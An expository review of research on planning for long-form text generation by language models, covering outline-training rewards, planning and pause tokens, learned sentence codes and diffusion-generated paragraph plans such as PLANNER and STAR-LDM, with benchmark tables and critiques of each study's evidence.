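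| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.49 | 35.85 | 26.09 |
| Best of eight | 34.80 | 35.92 | 26.85 |
| Trained with one reward per document | 33.42 | 36.03 | 27.60 |
| Trained with one reward per section | 35.61 | 38.84 | 31.16 |

On the smaller Qwen model, Xu and colleagues also added up the section ratings and used the total as a single reward for the document. This scored 34.16, so more detailed ratings explain some of the gain, and giving each section its own reward explains more. Gemini rated the text in both training and testing, which could have favored the new method. But a different rating model and human annotators both ranked the base model and the two training methods in the same order as Gemini did. The annotators' average ranks, from 1 for best to 3 for worst, were 1.84 for section rewards, 2.41 for document rewards and 2.72 for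 the base model.

Local rewards don't penalize a section for problems it causes in later sections. If the damage section leaves out the number of ruined houses, the cost section lacks a figure it needs, but the damage section's reward doesn't fall, because the coherence rating compares a section only with the ones before it. A good outline would prevent such gaps, but this method doesn't train the outline.

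Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCreative*, train outlining and writing together, and also train the model to decide whether to outline at all. Their reward has three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{rel}} + R_{\text{struct}} + R_{\text{len}}$$

The model produces six responses to each request. $R_{\text{rel}}$ is +2 if a judge prefers the response to another of the six and −2 if it doesn't. A program removes any plan before the judge sees the text. $R_{\text{struct}}$ is −5 if the model plans a short piece, such as a greeting, or fails to plan a long one. $R_{\text{len}}$ subtracts up to 5 points if a piece meant to be long is too short or one meant to be short is too long.

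Under these rewards, a long story without a plan earns at most 2 − 5 = −3, while one of suitable length with a plan earns at least −2, even if it loses the comparison. Training therefore favors an outline whether or not it improves the story. The reward also directly trains the model to tell the two kinds of task apart, though Wei and colleagues describe this ability as emergent.

The judge learned from about 49,000 human preferences between texts. The writing models trained on requests alone, with no example answers. The baselines were Qwen3 models that already write out some reasoning before they answer. Training raised scores on WritingBench, given here out of 100, from 77.1 to 82.4 for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 71.4 to 77.4 for the 4-billion one and from 63.1 to 73.7 for the 1.7-billion one. The two larger models also became better at recognising which requests called for a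 plan, with accuracy rising from 74.5% to 91.4% in the largest. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 64.7% to 56.8% even though its writing score improved the most, so much of that improvement probably came from the judge's preferences and the length rule rather than from knowing when to plan.

*OUTLINEFORGE* (Bao, He and Yang, 2026) trains a model to edit an outline step by step. The current outline is the state, and each edit is an action, such as moving a section or asking a language model to expand one. To create training examples, a program deletes or alters part of a paragraph in papers from a sample of 1,500 scientific articles, and the model learns to propose the edit that would repair it. Bao and colleagues estimate that most complete papers are 200 to 300 edits away from an empty outline.

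Bao and colleagues tested the method on writing literature surveys and measured how well the cited papers matched a reference list, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. With GPT-4o-mini and 200 editing steps, the method scored 0.35, against 0.29 for SurveyForge, an earlier system that outlines in one pass. GPT-4o-mini had no training on the new data, so the editing steps may account for much of the advantage. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the two methods scored nearly the same, at 0.249 and 0.243. A fine-tuned model with 3.8 billion parameters reached 0.42. Bao and colleagues give no formula for their reward, and their results come from both fine-tuned models and models with no extra training.

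Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ScaffoldAgent*, revise outlines during the research itself and leave the model's weights alone. Their system can split a section into subsections, merge overlapping ones or rewrite a section's purpose in light of new evidence. After each change it scores the outline by

$$U = \lambda_1 U_{\text{ret}} + \lambda_2 U_{\text{str}} + \lambda_3 U_{\text{gen}}$$

where $U_{\text{ret}}$ measures whether the change brought in relevant new sources, $U_{\text{str}}$ whether the outline is balanced and free of repetition, and $U_{\text{gen}}$ the quality of a trial draft. The $\lambda$ terms are fixed weights. Sections with low scores, and those the system has rarely visited, get attention first. The score works like a reward, but it guides a search for one report and teaches the model nothing for the next.

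Using DeepSeek-V3.2, the system scored 48.3 for report quality on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 43.7 for a single direct prompt and 35.3 for STORM, which finalizes its outline before writing. Removing the trial draft from the system's three-term score lowered report quality to 43.6 and citation accuracy from 62.2% to 50.8%, larger drops than removing either of the other terms caused. Like SuperWriter's training, this suggests that the best way to judge an outline is to write from it.

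### Seven frameworks compared

Researchers usually test a new system against baselines they choose themselves. In *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (August 2026), Song ran seven methods, four of which use outlines, on the same language model, deepseek-v4-flash. Song tested each method on single chapters, several chapters and whole books, and scored the texts out of ten with two sets of criteria, HANNA and WriteJudge.

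| Method | Outline | Model calls | HANNA | WriteJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperWriter | Paragraph list | 4–5 | 6.50 | 6.61 |
| Single call | None | 1 | 6.07 | 6.70 |
| Single call, told to think step by step | None | 1 | 5.93 | 6.17 |
| StoryWriter | List of events | 3–5 | 5.74 | 6.19 |
| CogWriter | Structured blocks | 2 | 5.69 | 6.00 |
| DOME | Five acts | 1 or more | 5.57 | 6.08 |
| Self-refinement | None | 2 | 5.50 | 6.06 |

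No method led at every length. SuperWriter had the highest HANNA score on single chapters, at 6.83, but fell to 5.89 on whole books, where both single-call methods scored 6.22. On WriteJudge, the plain single call led on single chapters and whole books, while SuperWriter was slightly ahead on texts of several chapters.

Song also scored the outlines separately. Methods with better outlines tended to produce better texts, but the relationship was loose, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.58 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation). An accurate, complete outline can still lead to a dull story, and a strong writing step can make up for a thin outline.

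These results are tentative. The writing scores come from six source texts, with three per method at each length, and most of the differences in the table are smaller than the variation between texts. The same model wrote and judged everything, so it may have favored its own style. Song checked the outline judge against human scores on only four samples. The frameworks also extracted outlines from existing texts and expanded them, whereas a user would normally start from a short request. Every method therefore started with a finished plot, which probably reduces the advantage of planning.

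Several frameworks ran in reduced form, including SuperWriter without its refinement stage and StoryWriter without its own writing component. The outline scores are also inconsistent, with one set ranking CogWriter second overall and another, from a larger sample, ranking it last at every length, below the single call. The comparison is stronger evidence that no framework is best in every case than it is for any particular ranking.

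### The plan or the extra computation

A system that outlines first generates more tokens, and usually makes more model calls, than one that writes directly. Its gains might come from the plan or from the extra computation. A fair test would let a system without an outline use the same amount of computation for extra drafts or revisions.

Sampling extra drafts can achieve much of the gain from training. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on the smaller Qwen model, choosing the best of eight versions produced 5.3 of the 6.1 points that section-level training eventually gained. On the 32-billion-parameter model, it produced only 0.1 of 3.0 points. All of these systems wrote from outlines, so the results distinguish the effect of training from that of sampling but don't measure the value of the outline.

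Revision is another possible source of the gains. *R2-Write* (2026) describes a model trained to reflect on its text and revise it, which outperformed several earlier models trained for long-form writing. The model also improved at expert-level translation. Planning what to say is unlikely to explain that gain, because the source text already fixes a translation's content and order. SuperWriter trains planning and revision together, so its overall score doesn't show how much each contributes.

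More calls don't guarantee better text, however. In Song's comparison, self-refinement used two calls without an outline and came last on HANNA. CogWriter and DOME used outlines and also scored below the single call on both sets of criteria. The strength of the underlying model may matter. Fan and colleagues' small networks became incoherent within a few sentences, while a 2026 model can organise a chapter without help, so an outline has less to fix.

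The most informative ablation comes from ScaffoldAgent. Yang, Jiang and colleagues kept the searching, outlining and trial drafts but allowed the outline only to grow, without merging or rewriting sections. Some runs used up the whole budget. Report quality fell from 48.3 to 41.7, below the 43.7 of a single direct prompt. The quality of the outline therefore mattered within the system, and a badly maintained outline was worse than none, even with heavy computation. The experiment does not show whether a model without an outline could have matched the full system by spending the same budget on drafts and revisions.

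## Planning tokens and learned sentence codes

A discrete plan code is much shorter than a written outline, which can run to hundreds of tokens. A program sorts sentences or reasoning steps into groups and gives each group a symbol, and a model learns to predict the symbol for the next sentence or step before writing that sentence or step. But the extra token can help the model for reasons unrelated to planning.

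### Labels for reasoning steps

In *Guiding Language Model Reasoning with Planning Tokens*, Wang, Caccia and colleagues (2023) added planning tokens to worked solutions, mostly of maths problems. A planning token is a new vocabulary entry that comes before a reasoning step (here, one line of the solution) and marks what kind of step it is. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses the term for the ordinary words in a solution that set its strategy.

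Suppose a model is calculating the repair bill for the flood report. One line multiplies forty houses by 15,000 dollars, and the next adds 200,000 dollars for the bridge. The simplest of the three labelling methods uses the arithmetic operation, so the first line gets a "×" token and the second a "+" token. The second method runs a language model on the problem and its solution, then averages the last-layer hidden states over each line. K-means clustering groups the resulting vectors around central points, and each line takes the label of its nearest centre. The third method trains an autoencoder called SQ-VAE to rebuild each line's vector from a weighted mix of a few learned centres, and uses the centre with the largest weight as the label.

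Each planning token needs an entry in the table that turns tokens into vectors and another in the layer that scores candidates for the next token. Together these entries add less than 0.001% to the model's parameters. Training uses the ordinary next-token loss, which also covers the planning tokens, so the model learns to generate them itself. Wang and colleagues updated all the weights of Phi-1.5. For the larger Llama 2 models, they trained only the new entries and LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to a frozen network.

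The table gives accuracy in percent on school word problems (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH), algebra problems (AQUA) and questions that require several facts (StrategyQA).

| Base model | Planning tokens | GSM8K | MATH | AQUA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | None | 12.5 | 1.3 | 27.2 | – |
| | Same at every step | 15.4 | 2.0 | 35.4 | – |
| | Arithmetic | 15.0 | 2.3 | 33.1 | – |
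| | K-means | 14.5 | 2.7 | 36.5 | – |
| | SQ-VAE | 15.8 | 3.3 | 34.3 | – |
| Llama 2 (7B) | None | 38.2 | 6.5 | 36.6 | 58.4 |
| | Same at every step | 38.5 | 6.7 | 37.8 | 59.1 |
| | Arithmetic | 39.5 | 5.6 | 38.2 | – |
| | K-means | 39.1 | 6.7 | 40.5 | 62.2 |
| | SQ-VAE | 40.0 | 7.0 | 41.3 | 62.8 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | None | 44.6 | 7.2 | 41.3 | 69.5 |
| | Same at every step | 47.9 | 7.9 | 42.5 | 70.3 |
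| | Arithmetic | 41.9 | 4.6 | 35.8 | – |
| | K-means | 49.6 | 8.4 | 44.1 | 71.5 |
| | SQ-VAE | 50.6 | 8.5 | 43.9 | 72.4 |

One of the two learned labellings scored highest in every column. Only the arithmetic labels are readable at sight, but the 13-billion-parameter model did worse with them than with no planning tokens. Wang and colleagues point out that a solution can double a quantity by adding or by multiplying, so these labels separate steps that belong together. Competition problems also go well beyond the four basic operations.

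### Pause tokens and the value of an extra position

Any added token gives a language model one more hidden state to use before it predicts the next word. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) studied this effect in *Think before you speak* with pause tokens, which are copies of one learned symbol that carries no information about the task. They put 10 or 50 copies after a question and ignored the model's output until the last pause. With a question of $K$ tokens and $M$ pauses, each layer can use $K+M$ hidden states for the first word of the answer, instead of $K$. The training loss skips the pauses because the model doesn't need to predict them.

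A 1-billion-parameter model with pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning beat an ordinary one on eight of nine tasks, with the largest gain, 18 points, on a reading test. Adding pauses only in fine-tuning gave smaller gains on about five tasks and lowered accuracy on GSM8K. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect some benefit. It proves that pauses enlarge the set of functions that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute.

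*Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, says planning tokens provide both extra computation and learned specialisation. The "same at every step" rows help separate the two, since that control adds tokens before each step but gives them no label. On Phi-1.5, the control averaged 17.6% and SQ-VAE 17.8%, so the labels added almost nothing. On Llama 2, the labels added 2.3 points at 7 billion parameters and 1.7 at 13 billion. With pause tokens only after the question, the 7-billion model averaged 34.5%, slightly below the 34.9% it scored with no extra tokens.

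The Llama result on GSM8K is less certain than it looks in the main table. Wang and colleagues state that they used six tokens per step in the main comparison, where SQ-VAE scored 40.0%. But in a separate test of token counts, SQ-VAE scored 38.8% with six tokens and the control scored 38.5%. SQ-VAE matched the 40.0% in that test with two tokens, where the control scored 37.9%. With ten tokens, the control was ahead by 0.1 points. The 3.7-point gain over the control on StrategyQA is better evidence that the labels matter. The labels probably help the larger models a little, and much of the rest of the gain comes from the extra positions.

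### Writing actions for ordinary prose

Cornille, Moens and Mai (2024), in *Learning to Plan for Language Modeling from Unlabeled Data*, applied the idea to 285,310 Wikipedia articles. They call their codes writing actions, and each one covers a sentence. The method has four steps:

1. A pretrained encoder turns each sentence $t_j$ into an embedding $\mathbf{z}_j$ of 768 numbers.
2. K-means sorts all the embeddings into 1,024 clusters. The number of the nearest cluster is the sentence's writing action, $a_j$.
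3. A separate network, the planner, reads the embeddings $\mathbf{z}_1, \dots, \mathbf{z}_{i-1}$ of the sentences so far and learns to predict $a_i$, the cluster of the next one.
4. The language model receives the predicted action $\hat a_i$ through an adapter, which adds the vector $\mathbf{r}^{\ell} = W^{\ell} E^{\ell}(\hat a_i)$ to its hidden states in the upper layers while it writes sentence $i$. Here $E^{\ell}$ looks up a vector for the action at layer $\ell$, and $W^{\ell}$ resizes it. Training adjusts the adapter with the usual next-token loss.

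The planner picked the correct cluster 24.7% of the time. To measure structure, Cornille and colleagues converted each generated article back into a sequence of cluster numbers. Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn that sequence into the real article's sequence. Latent perplexity measures how unusual the sequence is compared with those of real articles. Lower is better for every figure below.

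| Codes given to the model | GPT-2 small: perplexity | Latent perplexity | Edit distance | OLMo 1B: perplexity | Latent perplexity | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no fine-tuning | 32.89 | 438.1 | 4.26 | 13.08 | 374.2 | 4.83 |
| Same code for every sentence | 26.69 | 352.8 | 3.88 | 11.81 | 250.9 | 3.42 |
| Predicted codes, after training on true codes | 26.94 | 91.6 | 3.69 | 11.99 | 74.2 | 3.39 |
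| Predicted codes, after training on predicted codes | 25.55 | 205.9 | 3.78 | 11.46 | 178.2 | 3.31 |
| True codes in training and testing | 23.92 | – | – | 10.99 | – | – |

Most of the drop in perplexity comes from fine-tuning on Wikipedia, which the "same code" baseline also received. The predicted codes lowered perplexity by a further 1.14 for GPT-2 and 0.35 for OLMo. The baseline is not parameter-matched because it lacks the planner, which adds 116 million parameters and nearly doubles the size of the GPT-2 system. This matters less for OLMo, which has ten times as many parameters as the planner.

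The structure scores improved much more than perplexity, but they are based on the same clusters that the planner learned to predict, so they favor a model that follows the planner. They don't show whether a person would find the articles more coherent.

The table also shows a trade-off between following the plan and predicting words well. A model trained on true codes learns to rely on them, and about 40% of its sentences fall in the planned cluster. At test time, however, it has to use the planner's less accurate predictions, which raises its perplexity. A model trained on the planner's predictions has lower perplexity, but only about 20% of its sentences fall in the planned cluster.

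Cornille and colleagues also compared their external planner with an internal one, in which the language model predicts the codes itself, as in Wang and colleagues' method. Perplexity was lower with the external planner, by 1.22 with LoRA and 0.81 with full fine-tuning. However, the internal planner had to train on true codes, while the external system trained on predicted ones. In the main experiment, training on predicted codes instead of true ones was enough to lower GPT-2's perplexity by 1.39. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a separate planner plans better, though a separate planner has the practical advantage of working with more than one language model.

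Two follow-ups achieved small further gains. Mai, Cornille and Moens (2024), in *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling*, sampled ten plans, each covering the next ten sentences, and lowered GPT-2's perplexity from 25.54 to 25.32. Edit distance showed no clear trend, and they concluded that it is a noisy measure. Cornille, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-end Planner Training for Language Modeling*, trained the planner and the language model together. The language model receives an average of all 1,024 code vectors, weighted by the planner's probabilities, instead of the single most likely code. This makes the plan continuous, so a reader can no longer look it up as one code. Perplexity fell from 25.55 to 25.23 for GPT-2 and from 11.46 to 11.37 for OLMo. When they skipped the stage in which the planner learns to predict clusters, GPT-2's perplexity was no better than 25.80,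 so the sentence labels did help.

### Two sentences of the flood report

Cornille and colleagues list their ten largest clusters in order of size, with names that describe the contents. Two sentences of the flood report might receive these codes:

| Sentence | Likely cluster | A Wikipedia sentence from that cluster |
|---|---|---|
| At the last census, the town had 2,140 residents. | 1, Demographics | "The population was 23 as of 2002." |
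| The district opened its high school to stranded families. | 5, Schools | "2 High School is one of the four-star high schools in Jiangsu Province." |

Someone who sees a 5 before the model writes the second sentence can look up other sentences in that cluster and expect a statement about a school. They can't tell from the number that the sentence belongs to the rescue paragraph or that families are stranded. A sentence about rescue boats would probably get a different code, so there may be no single code to watch for the rescue paragraph.

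Some clusters are more useful for planning than others. "Origin", "Education" and "Career" follow the usual order of a biography, which a planner can learn. Cluster 7 groups Italian people and places regardless of their role in an article, and the example for cluster 8 is the fragment "Comput.". The planned code is also an unreliable guide to the text, since even the model that followed it more closely departed from it about 60% of the time. Some of those departures may be small, because different clusters among the 1,024 can have similar contents.

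### Semformer

A cluster number describes one sentence at most. Yin, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Semformer*, put several planning tokens between a prompt and its response and trained them to predict the whole response in compressed form. An autoencoder reads the real response and squeezes it into $k$ short vectors $z_1, \dots, z_k$. The language model's hidden states at the $k$ planning tokens must then match those vectors. The full loss is

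$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + L_{\text{AE}} + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert z_i - f(\mathbf{h}_{n+i}) \rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the next-token loss, $L_{\text{AE}}$ the autoencoder's reconstruction loss, $\mathbf{h}_{n+i}$ the hidden state at the $i$-th planning token after a prompt of $n$ tokens, $f$ a linear map and $\alpha$ a weight. After training, the autoencoder is no longer necessary. The planning tokens remain in the input, where they look just like pauses.

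Yin and colleagues tested this on the kind of path-finding task that Wyatt and colleagues cite against next-token prediction. Several paths lead out from a central point. The model sees all the connections in random order and must list the steps to a given endpoint. Only the first step requires looking ahead, because each later one follows from the step before. With ten paths of 20 points each, an ordinary GPT-2 Large solved 10.1% of cases, about the same as guessing the first step. A model with pauses solved 9.7%, and Semformer solved 99.6%. Extra computation alone did not help on this task, but a training signal about the whole answer did.

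The skill transferred poorly to graphs with more paths, though. After training on graphs with 20 paths, Semformer solved 60.2% of graphs with 21 paths and 2.8% of graphs with 25.

The gains on ordinary text were smaller. Yin and colleagues pretrained models of 125 million parameters. On Wikipedia text, perplexity was 37.5 for the standard model, 35.9 for the one with pauses and 35.6 for Semformer. On LAMBADA, which tests the prediction of words that depend on a long passage, the figures were 42.5, 43.3 and 38.8. When the researchers removed the planning tokens at test time, Semformer still scored 35.6 and 39.5, so most of its advantage came from training rather than from using the planning tokens at test time.

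### Codes that replace written reasoning

The successors from 2025 and 2026 mostly use learned codes to shorten reasoning. In Wang and colleagues' method, the model writes out each step after its code, whereas in *Token Assorted* (2025), codes from a codebook replace part of the written reasoning. *ImgCoT* (2026) turns the reasoning into an image and compresses the image into codes, and one version keeps selected steps as text. *LaDiR* (2025) represents each step as a block of continuous vectors instead of discrete codes, and generates these blocks by diffusion.

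*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) replaces all written reasoning with up to 128 symbols from a new vocabulary of 64. In the first stage of training, the model can use a written solution when producing the symbols but not when producing the answer, so information from the solution can reach the answer only through the symbols. The model is then trained to produce symbols from the question alone, and reinforcement learning rewards sequences that lead to good answers. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Token counts include the answer.

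| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Pause tokens | 78.6% | 142 |
| Gradual removal of written steps | 88.6% | 169 |
| Symbols, before reinforcement learning | 88.0% | 173 |
| Symbols, after reinforcement learning | 90.8% | 144 |
| Written reasoning, after reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 |

The symbols cut token use by more than 90%, with a loss of 1.8 points. The model also does much better with symbols than with pauses, so it isn't just using the extra positions. But training a model to skip its written steps, without any symbols, worked about as well as the symbols did before reinforcement learning.

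Learned codes are competitive in 2026 as a way to reduce the computation needed for reasoning. There has been much less progress in showing that they work as plans for long prose, since the writing-action experiments stopped at 1 billion parameters and relied on automatic scores. The newer codes are also harder to inspect. Shuffling Ramji and colleagues' symbols lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, so their order affects the answer. One symbol, labelled F, became far more common than the others during training, and the researchers leave its meaning to future work.

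## Paragraph plans made by diffusion: PLANNER and STAR-LDM

A continuous plan can hold far more detail than a code from a list of 1,024. But the system has to learn to produce new vectors that stand for sensible text, and training has to make the network that writes the text rely on them. In early attempts, that network often made little use of the vectors.

### Latent variables and posterior collapse

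*Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) used an autoencoder to give a language model one vector $z$ for each sentence $x$. The vector $z$ is a latent variable, meaning that the training text doesn't contain it and the model has to infer it.

In an ordinary autoencoder, the points between two encoded sentences often mean nothing. Partway between a sentence about shopping and one about a favorite animal, Bowman and colleagues' decoder wrote "horses are to buy any groceries". A variational autoencoder reduces this problem by encoding each sentence as a small cloud of possible vectors, $q(z \mid x)$, and pulling all the clouds toward one fixed distribution $p(z)$, usually a standard bell curve in every dimension. Training maximizes

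$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right) \le \log p(x)$$

The first term rewards the decoder for recovering the sentence. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the sentence's distribution over $z$ is from the fixed distribution, so it penalizes storing information in $z$.

The encoder can reduce the KL term to zero by producing the same cloud for every sentence. This makes $z$ useless, but a strong decoder loses little, because it can predict each word from the words before it. This failure is called posterior collapse, after the statistical name for $q(z \mid x)$. It happened in nearly all of Bowman and colleagues' straightforward training runs. Early in training, $z$ is mostly noise, so the decoder learns to ignore it, and the encoder then receives almost no training signal.

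Bowman and colleagues gradually raised the weight of the KL term from zero and hid some of the preceding words from the decoder. On the Penn Treebank, a standard test corpus, their model still did slightly worse than a plain one, with a loss of 101 against 100, and the KL term contributed only 2 of the 101. When neither model could see any preceding words, their model did better, with a loss of 125 against 135. Its KL term rose to 15, so the decoder used $z$ mainly when it had little other information.

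*Towards Generating Long and Coherent Text with Multi-Level Latent Variable Models* (Shen, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to paragraphs. One network turns $z$ into a series of plan vectors, one for each sentence, and a second writes each sentence from its plan vector and the words so far. The second network could still ignore the plan, so the paper adds another latent variable above $z$. This variable sets the distribution that $z$ is compared with, which lets $z$ vary more between paragraphs for the same KL penalty. The KL term was larger than in a standard model, a sign that $z$ held more information, and the generated paragraphs were less repetitive.

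Large pretrained models make collapse more likely because they already predict text well without a latent variable. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, found that standard training left the variable unused in such models. They gave extra weight to tokens that the original model predicted poorly, which tend to be where the solution method is determined. On algorithmic tasks such as sorting and pathfinding, the learned variable then matched distinct solution strategies.

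### How PLANNER makes a paragraph plan

*PLANNER* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system from Apple that first learns to represent paragraphs and then learns to generate new ones. In the first stage, an encoder based on the language model BERT reads a text of up to 512 tokens. The first 16 hidden states of its last layer, each with 1,024 numbers, become the plan, and a decoder based on GPT-2 learns to rebuild the text from them. Training uses the variational objective above but multiplies the KL term by 0.000005, so collapse would barely lower the loss.

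Using more vectors brings the rebuilt text closer to the original, but the gain is small beyond 16. Rebuilt hotel reviews had a BLEU score (overlap with the original wording) of 57.9 with eight vectors, 79.6 with 16 and 82.3 with 32. Zhang and colleagues chose 16 because fewer vectors are easier for a diffusion model to generate.

Besides allowing accurate reconstruction, a plan should tolerate small errors with only small changes in the text, because a diffusion model never produces exactly the right vectors. The researchers therefore replaced 30% of the input tokens with random ones during training and required the decoder to recover the original. The remaining KL term is meant to spread the vectors out smoothly enough for a diffusion model to learn their distribution. To test this smoothness, the researchers averaged the vectors of two unrelated paragraphs and checked whether the result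 decoded into fluent text.

Replacing more tokens made the space smoother but the copies less exact. In one rebuilt review, "36 hours at mandalay" became "36 hours at the airport", and a casino became a lobby. A plan for the flood report might similarly keep the fact that families sheltered in a school but change which school.

In the second stage, the encoder and decoder stay fixed while a diffusion network of 533 million parameters learns to produce plans. It receives a noisy plan $z_s$, the noise level $s$ and a condition $y$, which might be the opening sentences of a review or a label such as "positive". It learns to predict the clean plan $z$ by lowering

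$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\alpha_s}{1-\alpha_s}\,\big\|F(z_s, s, y) - z\big\|^2\right]$$

where $\alpha_s$ is the share of signal left at noise level $s$. The fraction in front makes mistakes more costly when the plan is nearly clean.

PLANNER starts with 16 random vectors and removes noise from them over 30 steps to produce a plan. The decoder then turns the plan into text, always choosing the most probable next token. The decoder doesn't receive the prompt, so the prompt can affect the text only through the plan. Few later systems have such a strict bottleneck.

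### PLANNER's results

Zhang and colleagues gave each system the first two sentences of a hotel review and had it write the rest. The table shows the share of four-word sequences that repeat earlier ones, the share of words that are distinct, and perplexity measured by GPT-2 Large.

| | Repeated sequences | Distinct words | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, searching for the likeliest text | 86.6% | 0.03 | 1.9 |
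| GPT-2 Large, sampling at random | 4.5% | 0.14 | 15.5 |
| Encoder and decoder without diffusion | 3.3% | 0.18 | 33.8 |
| Diffusion-LM, which denoises word vectors | 4.5% | 0.13 | 178.3 |
| PLANNER | 1.6% | 0.17 | 47.4 |
| Human reviews | 1.5% | 0.20 | 47.6 |

Repetition lowers perplexity, so the best perplexity here is the one closest to that of the human reviews. PLANNER came closest on both measures, even though it always chose the most likely token, which usually makes language models produce repetitive text.

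Diffusion accounts for only part of PLANNER's advantage. On general web text, GPT-2 Large with random sampling repeated 7.0% of its sequences, compared with 2.3% for the encoder and decoder without diffusion, 1.7% for PLANNER and 1.1% for people. Most of the reduction in repetition was therefore possible without a diffusion plan. PLANNER also had more parameters than the systems it beat, since it needs a decoder and a prompt encoder as well as the diffusion network.

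Three judges compared each pair of texts for 300 reviews. They found PLANNER's text more informative than fine-tuned GPT-2's in 55.1% of comparisons and less informative in 39.2%. PLANNER's text seemed more human to them than GPT-2's in 51.5% of comparisons and less human in 40.1%. Compared with real reviews, it seemed more human in 34.3% and less human in 48.7%. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask about coherence. PLANNER also followed a requested sentiment more reliably than GPT-2, with a classifier detecting the right sentiment in 94.9% of its reviews and 70.2% of GPT-2's.

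The decoder can turn a half-finished plan into text, so Zhang and colleagues could see how plans develop. In one example, PLANNER summarises a news story about a man arrested after several shootings. The earliest plans decode into vague phrases about police and a shooting. Later ones add the man's name and the charges, though the name changes several times. In the article, the suspect's car matched surveillance footage and a gun in the car matched evidence from the shootings. The plans merge these facts, so that the gun matches the footage, and near the end the footage becomes "forensic DNA", which is not in the article. Zhang and colleagues found that most invented details appeared in the late steps, when PLANNER was adding specifics to the plan.

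### A plan that the decoder can partly ignore

*Diffusion Guided Language Modeling* (Lovelace, Kishore and colleagues, 2024) replaced the 16 learned vectors with a single sentence embedding from Sentence-T5, an existing encoder whose vectors capture meaning more than wording. A diffusion network uses the prompt's embedding to generate an embedding of 768 numbers for the text that should follow. A small network then converts the generated embedding into eight vectors, which the decoder, a GPT-2 model, processes as if they were extra tokens.

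This decoder also receives the prompt, so it can generate text without using the plan. Lovelace and colleagues trained it on embeddings of the real continuation with varying amounts of noise added, and gave it each embedding's noise level. It learned to rely on clean plans and to fall back on the prompt when the plan was mostly noise.

To measure how closely the text followed the plan, they embedded the generated text and compared it with the plan the decoder had received. The similarity score was 59.1 with clean plans and 36.7 when noise had completely replaced the plan. With the system's usual noise, which has a variance of 0.05 and is added so that the decoder can correct small errors in a generated plan, the score was 58.5. The plan clearly influences the text, but much of the similarity comes from the shared prompt, since the score was still 36.7 without a usable plan.

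Planning once per passage takes a fixed amount of time, so the system took 7.4 times as long as GPT-2 to write 32 tokens but only 1.7 times as long to write 256.

### STAR-LDM: stop, think, write

The 2024 system used separate networks for planning and writing. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop-Think-AutoRegress*, combined them in STAR-LDM, in which GPT-2 Large helps to make the plan that it then writes from. Suppose the prompt is "By nightfall the water had reached the school, and". The model proceeds as follows:

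1. GPT-2 Large reads the prompt and stops before writing the next word.
2. The system draws a random vector of 768 numbers. A small network turns it into eight vectors, which GPT-2 Large reads after the prompt. A second small network uses GPT-2's output to estimate how much of the vector is noise, and the system removes some of it. After 50 such steps, the vector is a plan, perhaps one close in meaning to sentences about boats and blankets.
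3. The system adds a little noise to the plan, converts it into eight vectors again, and GPT-2 Large writes the continuation one token at a time.

For training, a program splits a passage at a random point into a prompt $x_{\text{pref}}$ and a continuation. Sentence-T5 embeds the continuation, and the program adds a random amount of noise $\epsilon$ to give $z_s$. The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + 5\,\mathbb{E}\left[w_s\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_s, s, x_{\text{pref}})\big\|^2\right]$$

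where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the next-token loss on the whole passage, with the noisy plan available during the continuation, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise, and $w_s$ sets how much each noise level counts. Knowing the noise is equivalent to knowing the clean plan, since one can subtract it.

This arrangement avoids the usual cause of posterior collapse because the encoder is already trained and there is no KL penalty to encourage it to remove information from the plan. The decoder could still ignore the embedding, but training discourages this because an embedding of the real continuation helps predict the text. For the prompt "I went to the carnival and", the embedding of a continuation about winning a pet made words such as "ring toss" and "gold fish" more likely, while the probabilities of function words changed much less.

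The third step adds noise with a variance of 0.1. As in the 2024 system, the noise makes the decoder less sensitive to small errors in a generated plan.

### Guiding the plan

Researchers can steer the denoising in two ways. One strengthens the influence of the prompt. At each step, the model estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it ($\varnothing$), then exaggerates the difference:

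$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_s, s, \varnothing) + w\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_s, s, x_{\text{pref}}) - \epsilon_\theta(z_s, s, \varnothing)\right]$$

With $w = 1$ this is the ordinary estimate, and with $w = 2$ the prompt counts double.

The other uses a small classifier, trained on noisy embeddings of labelled texts, to push the plan toward an attribute $y$ such as "not toxic". The system moves the plan in the direction

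$$\nabla \log p(z_s) + g\,\nabla \log p(y \mid z_s)$$

where the first part makes the plan more typical of real text, the second makes the classifier more confident that it has the attribute, and $g$ sets the strength. The language model's weights don't change, so a new attribute requires only a new classifier.

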